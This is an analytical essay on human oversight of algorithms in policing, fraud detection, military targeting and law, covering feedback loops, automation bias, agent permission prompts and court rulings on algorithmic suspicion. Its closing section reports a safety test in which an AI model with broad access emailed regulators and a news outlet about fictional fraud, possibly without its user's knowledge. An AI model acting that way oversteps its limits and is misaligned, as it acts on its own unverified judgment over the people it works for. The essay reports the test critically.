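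*Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), found a similar result in a simulation using a simple machine-learning program. The simulation started with two identical districts and equal patrols. In each of ten runs, all the patrols ended up in a single district, five times in one and five times in the other. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one, so a short trial could easily miss it. FRA stresses that in a real police force people would interpret and question the predictions.

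Ensign and colleagues also tested a remedy. If police go to one area 90% of the time, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in the other area. With this correction, the urn settled close to the true rates. Crimes that residents report are less of a problem because residents can call the police without a patrol nearby. Adding these reports to the data without the correction reduced the error but did not remove it.

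The same point applies to the fraud unit, where tips count as human first moves and are also the main source of evidence that the software did not choose. At r = 0.2, four cases in five come from outside the loop, but at r = 0.8 only one in five does, so the software learns mostly about the kinds of people it already flags. FRA says its findings could extend to fraud prediction, and recommends keeping a "clean" source of fresh data that the model's predictions have not influenced.

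A tip can be independent of the software and still be biased or unreliable, as when a neighbour reports someone out of a grudge. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar (2021) used simulated data based on Bogotá and found that even a system trained only on victims' reports can send too many police to some districts and too few to others, because victims in some districts report less.

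### Evidence from the field

The main field test gave less cause for alarm. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, either an algorithm or a human analyst, assigned at random, chose 20 small target areas, and officers received a map of them without knowing which had chosen. The ethnic make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, but more crime also took place there. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

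This result warrants caution. R Street, an American think tank, notes in *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* that the original 2015 report on the trial had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol. The algorithm also used reported burglaries and vehicle crimes, not arrests or drug offences, so it avoided the data most prone to feedback. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests. The trial also switched between algorithm and analyst from day to day, which is a good way to compare their immediate effects but a poor way to detect a bias that builds up over months in records they both use.

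More recent work suggests that simple methods can also produce feedback, and that its effects can vary over time. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime is densest, and found that both led to feedback. PredPol's method was usually fairer and more accurate on average, but patrols became less evenly spread in all eight of its scenarios, compared with six of eight for maps based on the past month's crimes and three of eight for maps based on a longer history. The bias sometimes eased temporarily as crime patterns changed. When the simulation used all types of crime, police attention often shifted towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac had found in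 Oakland.

Semsar and colleagues also note that an earlier study, which blamed PredPol's method for creating hotspots in randomly scattered crime, sent police only to the ten highest-ranked areas. Hotspots could have formed in those ten areas even if the method had scored every area the same. When resources are limited, as with the fraud unit's 200 places, a tiny difference in rank can determine whether there is an investigation.

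### A military loop that checks itself

Police get no data from streets they don't visit, but a patrol that finds nothing at least provides a check on the decision to send it. In war, even this check may be missing, because a force often has to judge the result of a strike with the same sensors and software that found the target.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a two-part essay from the US National Defense University, describes how this could go wrong. Software first filters the information and ranks the options. After the strike, information about its effects passes through the same data systems, so commanders infer the outcome instead of observing it. Unless someone keeps checking the system's outputs against outside evidence, they begin to confirm its earlier ones. Commanders then judge success by how well the results fit the model, and the loop becomes "self-referential".

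Annett and Giordano give no example, so the one here is hypothetical. Software identifies a house as a command post because of its radio traffic, and an officer approves a strike. The traffic stops, so the software records a success and gives more weight to that kind of signal in its next search. But the traffic would also have stopped if the house had belonged to a taxi firm. In that case, the software has counted a mistake as evidence for its method, and it ranks similar houses higher as a result. In Chin and colleagues' scheme, the loop's sensing has failed, and its decision-making then fails too because it relies on that sensing.

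This is a plausible danger, but the essay has no data on how often it happens. In the second part, Annett and Giordano state, without naming a system, that early uses of AI in intelligence and surveillance have already narrowed the options before a human reviewed them. They also say that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires human involvement in every engagement, but Horowitz rejects that reading.

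Their proposals include compulsory human checkpoints when an operation escalates past a set threshold, and decision logs that others can audit. A checkpoint would not have saved the taxi firm if the reviewing officer had seen only the software's record of the last strike. The officer would have needed independent evidence, such as a report from someone who had seen the house. Annett and Giordano acknowledge that checking a system against real conditions takes up some of the time the system saves, and that forces in a hurry will be tempted to skip the check.

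## When human approval is no longer a human decision

A person can still make the real decision in a case that software started. If the fraud unit's software proposes a claimant, and an officer reads the file, finds an undeclared account and opens the case because of that account, the officer has made a decision. The officer who approved the strike on the taxi firm may not have made one, having seen only the software's analysis of the firm's radio traffic. The records of the two approvals could look much the same.

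### What an approver needs

One way to tell whether an approval was a person's own decision is to ask whether they would have had a fair chance of noticing and refusing a wrong proposal. This takes information that does not come from the machine, time to consider it, the competence to understand it, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. This working list overlaps with four conditions that Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, take from earlier research: an overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. Courts and regulators have their own tests.

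Some of the clearest failures come from accidents. The people involved were supervising machines rather than approving proposals, but they lacked the same things an approving officer may lack.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could work the controls but had a false picture of the plant, and they took steps that uncovered the reactor's core, which then partly melted. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts that an instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and that no instrument showed whether water still covered the core.

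AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer, and the screens that ask people to approve their actions can leave those people just as ill-informed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four such screens. The conventional one doesn't show the reviewer the details of the action or the agent's earlier steps, even though a harmless-looking action may complete a series that breaks the rules. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a routine-looking request to run a set-up script. Whoever approves it also approves any code hidden inside the script.

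In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying the person as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, according to Chiodo and colleagues. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without help, but nobody could have acted on the warning in time. Approvals in war may be similarly hurried. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical fighter pilot who receives a rapid list of targets from an accompanying drone and overlooks a civilian aircraft among them. The reported 20-second checks on proposed targets in Gaza raise the same worry.

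Boeing misled regulators about an automated flight-control system on the 737 Max, so pilots' training materials did not explain it adequately, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A fraud officer who has never learned to assess a claim without the software may have a similar gap in knowledge. Even experienced staff can lose the skill once software does most of the assessments.

A person may also understand the problem but have no authority to fix it. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can answer complaints only with "that's all the computer will let me do". The clerk may know that the computer is wrong.

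Penalties for refusing are harder to illustrate, because an approval given out of fear looks like any other. The nearest well-known case is a refusal by Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and, against orders, decided not to respond with force. Petrov was right, and he did make a decision, but a system's safety should not depend on disobedience. Deterrents can also be small. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) notes that some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override. If agreeing takes only a click, that extra work gives a busy officer a good reason to agree.

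The five conditions give people the opportunity to decide, but they do not ensure that anyone takes it. Even when all five are met, an officer who wants to get home early may approve a case without reading it.

### Three ways to include a person

Chiodo and colleagues use the theory of computation to analyse the human role. They start from the *oracle machine*, a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the "oracle") and continue with the answer. In their version, the oracle is a person. They call a question a *real query* only if the answer can change the set of results the program can still produce. The power to stop the program altogether does not count. They use this definition to distinguish three kinds of arrangement, which they illustrate with a car's route planner.

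In *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real queries. A route planner, for example, offers the driver one route, which the driver takes or ignores. The program computes a total function, meaning it has a fixed result for every input, and the person can only prevent that result from taking effect.

In an *endpoint action*, the program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the final result. The planner shows several routes, perhaps labelled "fastest" and "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. Computer scientists call this a many-one reduction because the program turns the whole problem into a single question for the oracle.

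In an *involved interaction*, the program makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and continues computing after each answer. For example, the driver says, "I want to visit my sibling." The planner asks when, then what the driver needs to bring, then whether anyone else is coming, and each answer affects the next question. It may then recommend the train. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can consult the oracle as often as it needs.

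The number of questions is not a reliable guide to the kind of arrangement. If the planner always asks the same twenty yes-or-no questions, the driver is in effect choosing from a list of about a million combinations, which is close to an endpoint action. But a person can handle twenty questions much more easily than a list that long, so the practical difference may be large.

Under this classification, a fraud officer who can only approve or reject one name is a trivial monitor, whatever their rank. An officer who chooses one name from five performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the officer tells the software that a suspicious account belonged to the claimant's late mother, has it search again, and questions the new result.

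"Trivial" is a harsh word for the first officer's role. A driver who rejects the only route offered still has to find another, but when the officer rejects a case, the claimant gets no letter, which is what an innocent claimant would want. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. Their classification measures how much a person can shape the result, not whether the person can judge it. An officer with the full file, an hour to spend on it and the freedom to decide either way can make a genuine decision with a single click. Another officer might answer twenty questions mechanically without deciding anything, and Chiodo and colleagues warn that frequent exchanges can hide this kind of superficial engagement.

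They still favour involved interaction, because each question reveals something about how the program works and gives the person another chance to catch a mistake. But after a long exchange, it becomes hard to establish whose contribution led to a bad result. They regard this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it as unavoidable. Their scheme also does not show who made the first move, since it treats a person's answer to the machine's question and an uninvited intervention as computationally the same.

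### What people do with a machine's advice

Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, takes two forms. An officer who opens a case on a mistaken flag, despite contrary evidence in the file, makes an error of *commission*. An officer who overlooks an obvious fraud because the software did not flag it makes an error of *omission*. The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen a machine make mistakes ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are.

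Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green concludes that the vast majority of research does not support the policies' assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms. Automation bias persists even after training or explicit instructions to check the machine. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

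People also override algorithms badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. A high override rate therefore does not show that reviewers are correcting the algorithm's mistakes, since they may be adding their own. Green points out that the task is inherently awkward because agencies ask staff to spot errors in an algorithm that was adopted because it predicts better than they do.

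Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people defer to an AI's advice. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images of possible drone targets for 650 milliseconds each, and a symbol on each image marked it as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The first experiment had 135 participants, who met the robot in person or on a screen, and the second had 423, who took part online.

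| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Decisions about killing reversed after the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

The robot disagreed at random and participants were usually right, so its disagreements were usually wrong. Making it more humanlike had little effect. Participants changed their answers less often when they had first identified civilians, which suggests they took the task seriously.

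The participants were not soldiers, though, and the task did not resemble real targeting. Many were also close to guessing. In the first experiment, those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. It is reasonable for someone who is half sure to defer to a good adviser, but the participants were mistaken to assume that the robot was one. It had told them it could be wrong, and they had seen no evidence of its accuracy.

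In terms of the five conditions, the participants had unlimited time to study the final image, full authority and no penalty for disagreeing. They clearly lacked a way to check, because the symbol had gone. They also gave their own answer before hearing the robot's, a safeguard that Green considers promising, as do Holbrook and colleagues. It may not help much when the first answer is little better than a guess.

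The newest research concerns people who supervise AI agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people asked to approve actions as they arose allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. Repetition makes careful review less likely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer trusts the system, and even weaker evidence that the system deserves trust.

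Case-by-case approval still did better than setting rules in advance. In an initial sample of 94 people in the permission study, those who wrote their own rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one at a time. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the result fits the distinction between activation and initiation, because someone who sets limits beforehand cannot see the specific actions those limits will apply to.

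Some people openly resist a machine's advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, many participants doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These responses are better evidence of attitudes than of behaviour, because people who defer to a machine often do not realise it. Someone who would never let a robot settle a moral dilemma may also still trust it to recognise a vehicle.

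### The Allegheny hotline

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the score for removal risk reached 18, the tool marked the investigation as "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

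A technical fault then made the tool display some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

The staff used the tool. The share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score made investigation mandatory. They followed the tool less often when it was wrong, investigating 66% of all the cases it displayed as mandatory but only 57% of those it had marked as mandatory by mistake. When it showed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, they investigated almost 60% of the cases, compared with about 30% of other cases in that range. Social workers who visited the families accepted for services more than half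 of the cases the tool had scored too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the staff had apparently noticed real problems.

This is impressive, but staff were better at investigating cases the tool had underrated than at dropping those it had overrated. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear correction of scores that were too high, and staff still investigated most of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory. Overrated cases matter more to anyone worried about machines starting action against innocent people. Most of the errors were also small, and a score counts as wrong here if it differs from what the same model would have produced with correct data. Even that corrected score may have been wrong about the child.

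De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff could hear the caller's account and look up the county's records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether recruits who had always worked with the scores would do as well. The type of task may matter too. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, such as identifying a fault in a cockpit, and algorithm aversion mostly in predictions of people's behaviour. If that pattern holds, hotline staff may be more sceptical of a risk score than an officer would be of a machine that identifies a face or a vehicle.

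Allegheny also differs from the fraud unit because a person had already made the first move by ringing the hotline, and that call gave the staff evidence the score did not contain. When the fraud unit's software flags a claimant, there is no caller. The officer may have only the records the software has already searched, so an error in them could affect both the software's choice and the officer's review. The Allegheny study shows that people can correct a machine that ranks human reports, but it does not show that they would do as well with cases the machine started.

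### How adding a person can create new faults

Lawmakers often respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human reviewer. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is expecting a combined system to have the strengths of both, when it may have the weaknesses of both. The person may slow the machine down yet still not have time to think, or may apply its consistent recommendations in a biased way. The job also changes from doing the work to watching a machine do it, and people are poor at staying alert for long periods.

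Some faults arise only when people and machines work together. In August 2017 the captain of the American destroyer USS *John McCain* put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, without knowing that this removed safeguards and allowed steering control to pass unnoticed between helmsmen. A display showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The ship turned unexpectedly, and the resulting collision killed ten sailors. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to building a modified version of the system and installing it on its destroyers over the following decade.

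Green makes a similar complaint about government algorithms. An agency can praise its software's accuracy to justify adopting it, point to the human reviewer when someone objects, and blame that reviewer after a mistake. The promise of human approval may therefore let the agency use software it would otherwise have had to improve or abandon.

Crootof and colleagues take no general position on whether people or algorithms should make decisions. They first recommend that lawmakers state what the person is there to do. They list nine possible roles, which require different powers. Someone meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone meant to justify the decision to the person affected must understand the reasons for it, but doesn't necessarily need the power to change it. Someone meant to take the blame only has to be present. If a benefits agency calls its officers a safeguard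 against error but gives them no power to change decisions, stating their role openly would at least expose the mismatch.

They also want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, as some safety regulators already do. American railway rules require designers of certain train-control systems to give operators adequate warning before they must act, and timely feedback on what the automation has done and why. Companies must record their assumptions about human performance so that they can check those assumptions against experience. Other lessons include realistic training, such as the simulator sessions that Boeing now requires, and designing machines to fail safely when a person could not react in time.

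Before an agency used an algorithm for important decisions, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the task and that people can oversee it effectively. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The agency would publish its case, which the public or an elected body would have to approve before the algorithm went into use. If the algorithm needed frequent overrides to be trustworthy, the agency would have to improve it or do without it.

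Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring their reviewers after adopting the software. The Allegheny study suggests one reason a single successful trial would not be enough. Staff in the trial may have learned to judge cases without the software, a skill their replacements may lack.

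## Investigations that begin with an algorithm's suspicion

In Allegheny, someone called the hotline before the software produced a score. When software identifies the suspect, the main legal check is the predicate, the factual basis for suspicion. How strong the predicate must be depends on the action it is used to justify.

### Whose suspicion it must be

American police need very little justification to open an inquiry. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts "searches" and "seizures" by the government, and looking up a public record is usually neither. Under the US Attorney General's 2008 guidelines, FBI agents may carry out an "assessment" without any factual predicate if they have a proper purpose. A full investigation requires an "articulable factual basis", and a program's output can prompt either kind of inquiry.

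An officer needs reasonable suspicion of a crime to stop someone in the street, as *Digitizing the Fourth Amendment* explains. Searches and arrests require probable cause. For a search, this means a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime in the place searched, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). With some exceptions, such as emergencies, a judge must first issue a warrant that describes what the police may search.

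These standards developed around human observation. Andrew Ferguson's *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (abstract reproduced in Blackman, 2014) describes reasonable suspicion as generally coming from what an officer "observes or knows" about a particular person in a particular place. American courts let officers act on a colleague's knowledge, and they ask whether the facts justified the action, not what the officer privately believed.

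English law puts more weight on what the officer personally suspects. The official code on stop and search requires the officer to have formed a suspicion that is both genuine and reasonable. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), a case about an arrest under anti-terrorism law, the House of Lords held that an arresting officer could rely on a briefing but not on a superior's order alone.

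If software takes the superior's place, an English officer could not justify an arrest just by saying that the software had identified the man, but might justify it with facts the software had found. This is close to the reasons definition of the first mover. Under both countries' laws, it doesn't matter who suspected the man first.

### Starting with data instead of a suspect

Traditionally, the police identify a suspect and then collect information about that person. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* describes how some American investigations now reverse this order. The police start with facts about a crime, such as its time and place, and require a technology company to name the users who match those facts.

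*Chatrie* began this way. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, and cameras showed him apparently talking on a mobile phone. The police had no name, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building. Google first supplied an hour of location data without names. Officers picked some of the phones and received two hours of data on each, then picked from those and received three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

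The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June 2026 that obtaining these records was a search, even though they covered only a short period and were held in a company's database. It sent other questions back to the lower court, including whether the warrant was valid. The warrant had given officers very little guidance on which phones to pick.

A human can still make the first move in an investigation that starts from data. The police chose the place and time, and officers singled out Chatrie's phone from the list. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes an even clearer case. An undercover investigator was talking online to a suspect in a child exploitation case, whom investigators knew only by a username. The suspect mentioned asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025, investigators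 obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, to identify the user who had asked this. They had already singled out the suspect, and OpenAI's records only supplied a name.

*Suspecting with Data* (Fan, 2025) draws on Harvey Murphy's lawsuit to describe a robbery at a sunglasses shop in Houston. The shop's parent company ran face-recognition software on images of the robber. Nobody had chosen to look for Murphy before the software picked him out, and he was in California at the time of the robbery. The company's security staff prepared a witness before the police showed her his photograph, and she identified him too. Murphy says that other inmates beat and sexually assaulted him in jail before his lawyer established his alibi.

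Fan thinks lawyers focus too much on the Fourth Amendment, which protects privacy, when the greater danger is arresting the wrong person. Her main proposal is to require corroboration before the police arrest anyone based on such a search. She would also give defendants notice of the search and a hearing on its reliability, and let experts explain its weaknesses to juries. Requiring corroboration is sensible, but the witness in Houston shows how easily a match can influence the evidence meant to corroborate it, so that evidence would have to come from someone who did not know whom the software had picked.

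### Rich's argument about automated suspicion

In all these cases, the police already knew of a crime or had a suspect. *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (Rich, 2016) considers programs that can work without either. An "automated suspicion algorithm" applies machine learning to government data to find people likely to be involved in crime. For instance, it might detect that people who rent cars for one day and pay cash for several phones are often drug couriers, although either act alone is innocent.

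Rich divides the legal test for suspicion into two steps. An officer establishes facts, for example that a man has walked past the same shop window a dozen times, and then infers that the man may be planning a robbery. Cameras and other machines have long helped establish the facts, but automated suspicion algorithms also help draw the inference, which only people did before.

Rich's argument is roughly that an algorithm's output cannot justify a stop or a search by itself, because the law requires the police to consider all the circumstances and an algorithm uses only the data it has. It may flag a man for repeated short visits to a drug dealer's building when an officer at the door can see that he is carrying a plumber's tools. The output may still be useful, so Rich would let officers count it as one circumstance among others.

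One reply is that courts already accept something similar from drug dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a trained dog's alert can generally supply probable cause unless the defendant produces evidence against it. Like the algorithm, a dog can't take the plumber into account. But a drug dog reacts to a smell that drugs produce, whereas the kind of algorithm Rich describes relies on a correlation between crime and conduct that is usually innocent.

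Berman (2020) objects to statistical suspicion even when it is accurate. In her example, a model known to be 80% accurate predicts that a particular car is carrying drugs. Courts have consistently rejected this kind of evidence from human sources because it is not specific enough to the individual. Yet an 80% chance seems higher than the "fair probability" that the law requires, and an officer's hunch is unlikely to be as accurate. If courts reject the better evidence and accept the hunch, the police may search more innocent people.

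A model that is 80% accurate can still flag mostly cars without drugs. Suppose one car in 100 carries drugs, and the model correctly classifies 80% of the cars that do and 80% of those that don't. Among 10,000 cars, it would flag 80 of the 100 carrying drugs, but also 1,980 of the other 9,900. A flagged car would therefore have only about a 4% chance of carrying drugs. A court would need to know that probability, which depends on how common the crime is as well as how accurate the model is.

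Defenders of these algorithms also hope they will make the grounds for suspicion easier to review, because a judge could examine the factors a program uses but not an officer's hunch. That would work only if the police or the vendor disclosed the factors and the judge could understand them. Rich's rule also has a weakness, because an officer can nearly always add something to a program's output, such as that the man looked nervous. Unless courts check how much the addition contributes, the algorithm would in practice supply almost all the suspicion.

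American courts have given little guidance on this. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the case law on AI surveillance as in its infancy. Federal courts have generally allowed the police to use automatic number-plate readers, although one judge wondered at what point AI would make such surveillance too intrusive. *Chatrie* limits how the police may collect data from technology companies, but it does not settle what they may infer from data they already hold, such as the government records that Rich's algorithms use.

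### Matching abuse images

Courts have dealt much more fully with software that looks for known images of child sexual abuse. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021) describes how Google's trained employees look at an image, decide that it shows abuse and assign it to one of four categories. Google then stores the image's hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file that works like a fingerprint. Software compares the hashes of users' uploads with the stored ones, and Google reports any match to a national clearing house, which forwards it to the police. American law requires companies to report apparent abuse images they know about, but not to search for them.

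In June 2015 the software matched four attachments in Luke Wilson's email account. An investigator in San Diego opened them without a warrant, though nobody at Google or the clearing house had opened them first. He used what he saw to obtain warrants for Wilson's account and home, where officers found thousands more images. A court sentenced Wilson to 11 years in prison.

The "private search" rule determined whether the investigator needed a warrant. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so if courier staff open a damaged parcel and call the police, officers may look again at what the staff saw. They need separate legal grounds to go further. In a 1980 case, a company received somebody else's obscene films by mistake and read the labels on the boxes. The Supreme Court ruled that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before watching the films.

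The Ninth Circuit compared the category Google had assigned to the files to the label on a film box. It held that the investigator had learned far more by opening the files, and that Wilson kept his right to privacy in his own copies even though an employee had viewed another. It therefore overturned his conviction. In separate proceedings, a California appeals court had found the search of the same four files lawful.

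Federal appeals courts are evenly split on whether police need a warrant to open files flagged by hash matching. The Fifth Circuit in *Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *Miller* (2020) allowed police to open them without one, reasoning that hash matching is almost perfectly accurate, so officers learn nothing new. The Eleventh joined them in July 2026 in *Brillhart*, which the legal blog post *CA11* quotes at length. It reasoned that the computer had merely saved one person from confirming what another had already concluded. The Second and Fourth Circuits agree with the Ninth that a warrant is required. The Defender Services Office's *Fourth Circuit Holds Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Widening Circuit Split* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Fourth Circuit found even a detective's first look at files from a Google Drive account unlawful without a warrant.

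The argument from accuracy is strong when the two files are identical, but some systems also match files that are only similar, and an officer who opens one of those may well learn something that nobody knew. In a Wisconsin case, Snapchat's software flagged a 16-second video, and the clearing house confirmed it by matching it to "visually similar" files that people had viewed before. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026), the state's supreme court still allowed the police to open it. The defendant has appealed to the US Supreme Court, and the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists the petition for the justices' conference of 28 September.

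Courts can also avoid this dispute by relying on the provider's terms of service. In May 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that a user had given up his rights in his stored files by agreeing to those terms. In *Blocker v. United States*, his lawyers (Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2026) have asked the Supreme Court to reject this reasoning in light of *Chatrie*.

Requiring a warrant may not change the outcome much. The American Spectator's *What Google Finds, the Government Sees*, an opinion piece that favours the requirement, cites a Harvard study in which 93% of warrant applications succeeded at the first attempt. It adds that the Second and Fourth Circuits let prosecutors use the evidence anyway. A match can also be good grounds for a warrant. Devin's Digest (2026) summarises a May 2026 ruling that a hash match amply supports the inference that a suspect has abuse images, even if no agent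 has viewed the file, although that warrant application also relied on other evidence.

This is consistent with Rich, because a hash match identifies a file that a person has already judged illegal and predicts nothing from innocent conduct. Nobody at Google had singled out Wilson before the software did, but the reason for suspecting him came from a person.

### Passenger data in Europe

European law is more specific about what people must do. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking details to a national police unit, whose software compares them with databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. After a Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld it but interpreted it narrowly in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022).

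The court held that a person must individually review every automated match before the unit passes it on for action. Reviewers need clear criteria for checking whether the match is correct and free of discrimination, and their conclusion takes precedence over the software's. This mattered because human review in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks had been wrongly matched.

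So if the software flags 600 passengers, reviewers should clear at least 500. This override rate of over 80% protects many people from needless questioning. But the software still makes the first move against each of the remaining 100 or so, unless it found them on a list of wanted people.

The court also prohibited self-learning systems that could change the assessment criteria without human involvement. It noted that such systems may make it impossible to understand why a program flagged someone, which would prevent both the reviewer and the passenger from properly challenging the result. Under the prohibition, software can still pick out individual passengers, but people must decide what category of passenger it looks for. The organization Article 36 wants a similar limit on weapons that could alter their own target profiles.

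The ruling's weak point is that it relies on reviewers genuinely checking the matches. A false-match rate of five in six is at least evidence that they reject many of them. It does not show how many of the remaining matches were also wrong, or how many dangerous passengers the software missed.

### The Xinjiang platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, operated with far fewer restraints. It gathered data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits by officials, mostly to watch Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch examined the platform's mobile app for a 2019 report and found that it treated many lawful habits as suspicious, including using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and seldom talking to neighbours.

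The platform sent local officers the names of people it had flagged. Through the app, the officers received instructions to investigate and entered their findings, which went back into the platform. The fraud unit's process was the same, except that the people flagged here faced detention rather than a letter.

In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese government documents that include figures for the week of 19 to 25 June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang that week. The authorities detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", their term for the internment camps, and placing another 706 in criminal detention.

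These figures cover a single week at the height of the campaign and do not show how carefully officers considered each case. They also do not give a follow-on rate, because they do not separate people the platform flagged because of earlier investigations from those it flagged for other reasons. Officers evidently did not detain everyone, but they had little reason to be lenient, since the government was pressing them to detain large numbers. Officers in Xinjiang usually sent the people their software flagged to a camp, whereas the reviewers of European passenger data rejected most of what their software proposed.

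Officials, not the software, were to blame for the campaign. They had decided to intern people on a huge scale and had defined suspicion so broadly that almost anybody might qualify. The software supplied the names, which it could do much faster than informers.

### AI systems that report people

General-purpose AI models may also come across evidence of wrongdoing while doing other work, although they were not built to look for suspects as the systems above were. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published the results of its safety tests on a new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional drug company, with access to the company's files and email. Its instructions encouraged it to act boldly for values such as honesty and public welfare. When it found documents suggesting that the company had falsified a clinical trial, it emailed American regulators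 and offered evidence to a news organisation.

The company and the fraud were fictional, so nobody came under investigation. Anthropic reported that the behaviour appeared when the model had unusually broad access and instructions to take initiative, and warned that a model might act on incomplete or misleading information. A disgruntled employee, for example, could plant forged documents for it to find.

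Such an email would look like an anonymous tip to the police, and they could check it before acting. But the model, not a person, would have decided whom to report, possibly without its user's knowledge.

AI companies also report their own users, and as far as is known, people make the final decision. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its systems send conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

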